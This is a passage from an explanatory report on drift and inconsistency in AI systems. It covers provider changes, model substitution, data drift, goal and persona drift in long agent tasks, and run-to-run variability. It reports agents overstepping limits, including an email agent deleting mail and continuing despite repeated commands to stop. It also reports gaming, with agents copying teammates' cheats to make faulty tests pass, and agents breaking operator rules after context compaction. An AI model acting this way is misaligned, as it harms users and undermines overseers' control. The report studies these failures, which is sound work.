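| 16–20 April | Brevity instruction | People using Claude Code with the affected models |

In early April, two users could easily have disagreed about whether the system had got worse. Someone who had chosen high effort and worked without long breaks would have seen no decline, while someone who kept the default effort and resumed a morning session after lunch would have met two problems at once. A plot of all the complaints would have shown a vague decline that began in March, varied from person to person and did not quite match any single release.

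Averaging also hides a fault that affects few sessions. Suppose one session in ten sits idle for more than an hour, and the bug cuts the success rate in those sessions from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls only from 80% to 78%, which could be ordinary week-to-week variation.

Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, for a different reason with each change. The tests had detected a small loss from the change in reasoning effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The original evaluations were too narrow to catch the effect of the brevity instruction. The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and trials by the company's staff, because it appeared only in sessions that had gone stale. Staff were also often using a different version of the product from the public one. An internal experiment with message queues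 made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt.

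### System prompts

A new system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour for everyone within minutes, without any training. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which an altered prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

In May, Grok began answering questions on unrelated subjects, such as business software, with comments about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone bypassed the company's review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or publish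 the added text. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot's account of its own history is poor evidence.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers identified the lines responsible by testing the prompt with parts removed. One line described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others instructed it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Together, these lines led Grok to repeat whatever extremism was already in a thread. The harm therefore depended on the input as well as the prompt, so a probe set of polite questions might have missed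 it.

Old code may be only part of the explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests in which the Times asked Grok the same questions at different times. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. Some of the drift was thus accidental and some was company policy, and users could not have told which was which from the answers.

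### One model in place of another

A system's behaviour can also change when the provider sends requests to a different model, even if no model has been altered. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, it added automatic checks for possible cyberattacks. If they flag a request, a less capable model, GPT-5.2, answers it instead (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*). OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic (*Cyber Safety*). At one stage, only a test version of its command-line program told users about the switch, with notices in other products due within days. Until then, a programmer whose harmless security work triggered the check could have received weaker answers without learning why. Software that calls the API gets an error message when access is suspended, according to a company notice quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer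 forum. Such an error is at least easy to detect.

Some API names are designed to point to different model versions over time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI provides so that developers can try the model used in ChatGPT. In each test, another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas for 20 turns. The paper compared its results from early October 2025 with those of an existing benchmark that had used the same 14 opening prompts in mid-August. In August, the model's harmful responses, such as reinforcing a delusion, outweighed helpful ones, such as pushing back, by roughly ten to one. By October, helpful responses outweighed harmful ones by a similar margin. A dated version of GPT-5 graded the responses for this comparison. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, so a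 change in the test is unlikely to have caused the reversal, but what OpenAI changed is unknown.

Substitution is harder to establish when a name is supposed to refer to one particular model. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, using the ordinary chat windows and always starting a fresh conversation. Each configuration scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms, with a short comment on each.

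Vasilyev also asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026. On 18–21 and 23–24 September it answered August 2026, and its other answers changed on exactly those days.

| Sonnet 5's answers | 23 days with a January cutoff | 6 days with an August cutoff | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of comments | 71.0 characters | 82.5 characters | < 0.0001 |
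| Average size of a reform's effect (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.41 | 0.0004 |
| How contested a reform is (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.49 | < 0.0001 |
| Presidential actions scored zero | 2.1% | 4.6% | 0.02 |

The p-values come from comparing the real split with all 475,020 ways of choosing six days from the 29. Vasilyev left out 28 September, when Sonnet 5 gave both cutoffs. For comment length, fewer than one split in 10,000 produced a difference this large. On 22 September, in the middle of the episode, the model again reported January, and its comment length and its ratings of how contested the reforms were returned to normal for that day.

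Models' statements about themselves are often wrong, so a changed cutoff alone would be weak evidence. But the change closely matched changes in length and judgement, which is much stronger evidence, and Vasilyev concludes that Anthropic probably served a different model or configuration under the same name. It was not the newer Sonnet 5.5, whose stated cutoff was June 2026. Sonnet 5's scores for the presidential actions hardly changed, so the practical effect was modest.

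Two other services changed during the same month. On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a redesigned product. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, and its average confidence in its scores for those actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Mistral's release notes mentioned the migration, but its documentation did not state which model ran the new version. Claude Opus 5 became unusually neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. At its highest effort setting, it gave 14% of presidential actions a score of zero on those days, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. The pattern ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The stated cutoff and published system prompt did not change, so the cause remains unknown.

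Such changes also occur outside chat interfaces. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints for a little over four months and detected 37 suspected changes.

### A changing world around an unchanged model

A system can also become less useful even if no part of it changes. Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without sepsis. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alerts are correct.

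The hospital then opens a large ward for routine surgery, and only 20 of every 1,000 patients now have sepsis. This change in the patients is data drift. The unchanged model raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 14% of its alerts are right. Nurses who had learned to expect almost half the alerts to be real may start to ignore them. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it rises slightly, from 89.0% to 89.8%, as the model correctly raises no alert for a larger share of patients.

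Concept drift could do similar damage on the original wards. If a new virus gives many patients a fever and rapid breathing without sepsis, those signs indicate sepsis less reliably than they did when the hospital tested the model. Suppose the model now wrongly flags 25% of patients without sepsis, up from 10%. It still catches 80 of the 100 real cases but raises 225 false alerts, so only 26% of its alerts are right. The hospital could respond to the new ward by setting a separate alert threshold for surgical patients, but to respond to the virus it would need to retrain the model on new examples so that it learns to tell the two illnesses apart.

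News may also change the answers of chatbots that can search the web, though it seems to have mattered little in Vasilyev's experiment. On a scale from −5 to +5, a chatbot's two scores for the same presidential action differed on average by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more when they were given 25 days apart than when they were given one day apart. Mistral was the exception, mostly because of its redesign. But every action on the list was more than seven months old, so a month of news had little to add, and questions about current events would be a harder test.

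Users change as well. According to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, people who doubted in 2023 that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse tended to attribute the complaints to users noticing more of a chatbot's limitations the more they used it. Complaints could therefore rise steadily even if the system had not changed. Early reports of the real faults at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 looked much like such complaints, and the company identified the causes only after users sent specific examples that its engineers could investigate.

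## Does an agent's behaviour shift during a long task or conversation?

An agent can start to behave differently partway through a task even if nobody updates it. The model keeps no memory between steps, so before each action the harness resends the context: the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the agent's earlier actions and the results from its tools. The model's response distribution P(y | x, c) can therefore stay fixed while the context c grows, and the same request x may get a different response y late in the task. A new session usually restores the original behaviour, because the context is short again.

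Suppose an operator tells a refund agent to ask a manager before paying out more than $200. During a long shift, that rule can lose its force in four ways:

- The instruction recedes. At first it makes up much of the context, but after 300 messages it is a tiny fraction, and the model may give it less weight.
- The agent imitates itself. If it once pays $250 without asking, that payment stays in the context as an example and makes another one more likely.
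- A summary omits the rule. When the context gets too long, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, a step known as *compaction*. The summary may list every open refund and leave out the $200 limit.
- New guidance arrives. The agent may read a note in its stored memory, or a message from another agent, and treat it as an instruction. Stored notes can carry the change into later sessions.

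Li and colleagues provided early evidence in 2024 that instructions lose influence as a conversation continues. They found that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). They suggested attention decay as the cause. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) explains this as the system prompt losing relevance relative to the growing conversation.

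*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents kept following rules that required something in each reply, but became less likely to follow rules that prohibited something. The worst case was Mistral Large 3, which obeyed the prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, yet met the requirements every time. This may be because models imitate their earlier replies. A required status line, for example, appears in every reply and gives the model another example to copy, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves nothing in the text to copy.

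### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents would keep to a goal while running a fictional investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented one quarter, and the agent received new prices and could buy or sell stocks. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

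In some tests, emails and news articles argued for the opposite goal without instructing the agent to change. Arike and colleagues measured drift as the drop, compared with no pressure, in the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks that fit its assigned goal. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2. When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents assigned to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those assigned to cut emissions. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal greatly reduced drift.

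In other tests, the agent first had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps as a temporary means to an end, then return to cutting emissions. After the switch, it could fail by continuing to buy high-emission stocks or by keeping the ones it already had. Keeping old stocks was consistently the larger problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost no high-emission stocks after the switch, but the longer the profit phase had lasted, the more of its old ones it failed to sell. An operator who reviewed only its new purchases would have thought it had fully returned to cutting emissions.

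The models differed widely. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even when the profit phase filled more than 90,000 tokens.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift mostly fell far below its original level, so distance from the instructions was not enough to explain it. When they instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's own with random strings, drift increased with the number of these examples. This suggests that agents were imitating their earlier behaviour, though most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. The first test may also understate the effect of distance, since a model can probably ignore one repeated token more easily than months of business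 activity.

Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models because the best agent already did so well on it. A replication by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), *Inherited Goal Drift*, suggests they were right. It put newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, through 30 steps of similar pressure. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models showed almost no drift.

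The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the transcript of a 30-step run by GPT-4o mini and had them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. When the transcript included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned. Most of the other models spent new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks, which is the same failure that Arike and colleagues had found.

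Some of these failures may have been misunderstandings, since GPT-5-mini did much better when the system prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held. The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Their assigned goal there was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first, so many people would welcome goal drift in that test.

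*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily abandoned rules that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon security or privacy. Violations tended to increase over time, especially under pressure. All of these experiments used live models, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

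### When a summary drops a rule

Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. According to a post that Willison quotes, her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and the agent lost her instruction and began clearing out old email. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that it continued despite repeated commands to stop. The lost instruction can explain why the agent started, but probably not why it continued, since her commands to stop were new messages.

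*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested for this kind of failure. An agent read a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, did some unrelated work, and then received a request that would break the rule. Across seven models and nine rules, no agent broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, the violation rate was 30% overall, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

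The missing rule explains these violations well. Three other models voted on whether 81 of the summaries had kept the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 cases where the summary had kept it, and in 40% of the 63 where it had not. In a smaller test, Chen had agents work from one another's summaries, and how often they broke the rules depended heavily on which model had written the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke them 93% of the time with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's.

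Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as spending limits, by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6, because models often refuse to leak passwords or delete production data even when no instruction forbids it. An operator who tests only for obvious dangers could easily miss the larger increase.

The violation rates Chen reports depend on how severely the harness shortens the context. They rose from 7% with a 300-word summary to 28% with a 15-word one. Repeated compaction also raised the rate, which reached 78% after four rounds. Putting the rule back into the context after each summary took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, at least when nobody was trying to defeat the fix. Compaction can remove a rule while working as designed, unlike the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning, which was a mistake in the harness.

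### Does the assistant's manner change?

A model may keep to its task but gradually depart from its usual character or assigned role, which researchers call *persona drift*. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked this drift in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, by measuring how closely their internal activity resembled that of the default assistant. The models drifted most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and were generally stable in conversations about coding.

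In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found drift in real coding sessions, some of them thousands of steps long. At several points they copied the context, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A model might answer that it has no preferences after filler, but choose Python after a real session. Another model graded how closely each answer matched the normal assistant style, from 0 to 3.

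For one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after filler. In the wider set of 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Text from an unrelated coding session produced a similar shift, and compaction neither removed the shift nor made it much worse. Real coding work seems to change many models' style early on, rather than gradually weakening an instruction's effect.

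The size of the effect is uncertain. In the wider set, the main judge's scores dropped by 0.165 points on average, but the average rose or fell depending on which of five judge models did the scoring. Their scores were more consistent on which models drifted most. Newer models are not reliably steadier. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added newer models and found a drop of 1.20 points for Opus 5, almost none for GPT-6, and something in between for Fable 5.1.

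A change in style can have practical effects. Four older Anthropic models, when told to return a single command with no introduction, broke the format more often after a real session than after filler. Ding and colleagues found no such harm when models continued the same coding task, where the earlier context contained useful information about the files.

Artificial long contexts can also mislead researchers by producing what looks like drift. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) filled the context of an agent called Ada with repeated copies of one bureaucratic passage, and its answers to different questions became less distinct from one another. With varied text, Tanner found no measurable change through 150,000 tokens.

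### What a survival curve shows

A final success rate shows how many agents failed, but not when. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, ICLR 2026) studied the timing with survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Its task was based on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. An agent could take one point at any of 20 steps, which ended the run, or wait until the end and receive two.

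Bogdanov and colleagues ran the task 84,540 times with eight models. The *hazard* at step t, h(t), is the share of agents still waiting that take the point at that step. The survival curve S(t) shows the share still waiting afterwards:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

About 6.2% of agents took the point at the first opportunity, and 82.4% waited until the end. At each of the remaining 19 steps, an average of about 0.7% of the agents still waiting took the point (0.938 × 0.993¹⁹ ≈ 0.82). Agents were by far the most likely to fail at the first step, which would be surprising if they failed only because they gradually lost commitment.

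That average combines several patterns. The curves for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku were nearly flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mainly at the start, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second risky period near the end. Two agents with the same final success rate could therefore suit different jobs, and a five-step test would not reveal a weakness that appears at step 18.

The agents' stated reasons also changed. Early on, they most often mentioned wanting the reward. Later they weighed costs and benefits more often, and some said they were tired of waiting. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were probably reproducing the way people talk about self-control, and do not take these statements as evidence of real fatigue.

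These results are weak evidence of how often a current agent would abandon a real task. Most of the models were small or old, and the experimenters told some agents to play characters. At any given step, the odds of taking the point were 8.65 times higher for an agent playing a child than for one playing an adult, but an agent that plays an impatient child is arguably following its instructions well.

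### Copying a teammate's cheat

Other agents' work can change an agent's behaviour much faster. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

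Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

In those teams the agents had produced the cheats themselves, so some problems may simply have encouraged every agent to cheat. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record, and one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was probably so high because the agents had read a sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases even with an empty record, while team agents that did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

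Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided the system had not accepted the cheat. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if there was no warning, 12 if there was one warning and 2 if there were two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

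The effect could continue into the next problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the notes carried little of the behaviour forward. Agents also copied their own past conduct. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's.

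Vaid tested recent models, but the 94% figure applies to only one of them. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating also depended on the problem. On one problem, in networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, no agents cheated. Testing each agent alone would have missed most of the cheating.

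### A stability index from a simulation

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, considers teams of agents that work together for months. The paper proposes an Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity in meaning of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
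| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of use; settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages needed to hand over a task; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length; new kinds of error; how often people intervene |

The index averages the three measures in each group, multiplies each average by its weight and adds the results. It signals drift when the total stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

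This design can hide a serious failure. Suppose people suddenly have to correct everything the agents do, so the intervention measure falls from 1 to 0 while the other measures stay at 1. The index falls by only 0.20/3, to about 0.93. No single measure can lower it by more than 0.10, so at least three have to get worse before the alarm goes off.

Rath simulated 847 workflows and did not measure any deployed agents. The simulation represented periods of 3 to 18 months and imitated the behaviour of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rath reports that task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones, a relative fall of 42%. The simulation's own settings determined which answers counted as correct.

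The 42% fall therefore follows from the simulation's assumptions, as does the finding that drift typically became detectable after 73 interactions and then accelerated. The p-values below 0.001 show only that the two simulated groups differed, and running more workflows could make them smaller without providing any evidence about real agents. The comparison is also partly circular, because Rath used the index to decide which systems had drifted, then reported that those systems needed more human intervention, which is one of the things the index measures.

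Rath describes the results as simulated but also writes that they validate drift as "a critical reliability concern", which would require data from real systems. The experiments on live models don't show a general pattern of accelerating decline either. Repeated compaction compounded the violations Chen reported, but the style change Ding and colleagues measured appeared early and then weakened slightly.

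### A model built for long runs

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that during limited internal use, a model designed to work on its own for very long periods had shown unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. According to IT Brief UK, the company also changed the model's training after finding that it remembered instructions less reliably in long runs. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, so its mathematical ability did not ensure that it would keep following instructions.

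## How alike are an agent's actions across repeated runs and different settings?

To recognise drift, an operator first compares fresh runs of the same task to see how much the agent's behaviour varies when nothing has changed. The operator can then change one thing, such as the wording of the request, and check whether behaviour differs by more than it did between runs with the same setup.

### Scoring repeated runs

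Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define three kinds of consistency. *Outcome consistency* depends on whether the agent succeeds or fails each time it attempts a task. If it succeeds in a share p of its runs, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the answer from 1 gives the score for that task:

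1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. A success rate of 90% gives a score of 0.64, and a success rate of 50% gives 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds.

Operators who want a score that counts only success can use *pass^k*, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this is pᵏ. An agent with a 90% success rate then has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸).

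| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | Chance that eight runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.64 | Almost 0% |
| 0% | 1 | 0% |

An average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k, because some tasks are harder than others. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one of the two harnesses, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. If its chance had been 34.4% on every task, it would have solved only 0.5% of them five times in a row (0.344⁵). Its actual pass^5 was 15.5%, because it solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed was 52.9%. That figure is relevant to a programmer who can test five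 patches and keep one that works, but pass^5 matters more to a company that leaves the agent unattended.

*Trajectory consistency* compares the steps an agent takes in different runs. One score compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares the order. Suppose a refund agent confirms receipt of an item, restocks it and pays the customer in one run, but confirms, pays and restocks in the next. Both runs contain the same actions, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the three steps, so the second score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The change in order is harmless here, but an agent that pays before it confirms receipt may refund a customer for a parcel that never arrives.

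*Resource consistency* measures how much cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues divide each quantity's standard deviation by its mean, average these ratios, and convert the average, v, into a score of e⁻ᵛ. If runs cost $1 on average with a standard deviation of 20 cents, the score for cost alone is 0.82.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The team used 26 of its 50 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The team planned to run every task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it.

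Accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness (how well accuracy holds up when wording, data formats or tools change) and predictability (how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results). On Princeton's public results page, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across agents, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. In late November 2026, the newest models on the page were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in later models.

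Part of the flat trend comes from counting constant failure as consistency. The agent with 16.7% accuracy ranks fifth of the 15 for outcome consistency. The tracker also has pages for single models, including *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| Model | Accuracy | Outcomes | Mix of actions | Order of actions | Resources |
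|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.613 | 0.783 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.811 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.883 | 0.815 | 0.840 |

These accuracy and outcome figures match three runs of each task, not the five that the paper describes. If there were three, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on 7 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 6 and GPT-5.5 on 5. Claude 3 Haiku failed at least 16 tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved at least 18 every time. That would be a very large improvement for the airline's customers, yet outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83. The formula doesn't fully explain this finding, though, because GPT-5.5 still had mixed results on about a fifth of the tasks, and its entire gain in outcome consistency over GPT-5.2 comes from one task.

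Using so few runs also inflates the scores. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but over three runs it scores 0.33 on average, because three runs sometimes agree by chance and can never split evenly. The formula in an early preprint of the paper wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results, even one that the agent solved four times out of five. The team has since corrected the formula.

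All 15 agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Scores for the mix of actions ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, and scores for order from 0.58 to 0.78. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs. The tests may also have put some newer models at a disadvantage. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so these ran at their default settings, while the other models ran at zero.

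### Same tools, different details

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) looked more closely at what agents send to their tools. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each attempted 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or emailing a contact, ten times at a temperature of 1.0. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so they added no variation.

The order of tool calls was fairly stable, with an average score of 0.87. The arguments, or details an agent passes to a tool, such as a date or a search phrase, scored 0.69. Part of this gap comes from Yagubyan's scoring method, which counted arguments as completely different whenever two runs called different tools at the same step. The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

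Yagubyan calculated the order score the same way as Rabanser and colleagues, but Yagubyan's 0.87 is higher than any agent's score in the Princeton tracker, probably because the tasks were short. Even the tasks Yagubyan classed as hard took only three tool calls on average, so the agents had few chances to diverge.

Vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" made agents less consistent. The score for arguments was 0.52 on these requests, compared with 0.72 on clearer tasks. An operator can therefore reduce variation by writing clearer instructions as well as by changing models. Some of the variation on vague requests is harmless, though, since several plans may be equally good.

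Variation in tool arguments didn't significantly predict failure on these tasks, but the effect depends on the argument. Two differently worded searches may find the same email. But if an agent issues a refund of $200 instead of $20, it overpays the customer by $180, even if it called the right tools in the right order.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. At temperatures above zero, the software picks the token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different text. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token, so in theory the text should be identical every time.

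Models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

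The cause is rounding combined with shared servers. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its steps. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one ranks highest.

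Engineers can prevent this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the same approach. People who use a model through a company's API depend on the provider to install such a fix.

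Rounding affects close decisions most. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs because of effects like this. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a refund agent is almost certain to approve a request, rounding will hardly ever change the decision, but it could change the outcome of a borderline case.

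A small difference between two runs of an agent can grow, because each action becomes part of the context for the next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the overall scores steadier. With one of the two harnesses, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of tasks across ten identical evaluations at temperature zero. A temperature of zero can also lower an agent's success rate. With the simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview's average success rate was 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

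### Rewording the request

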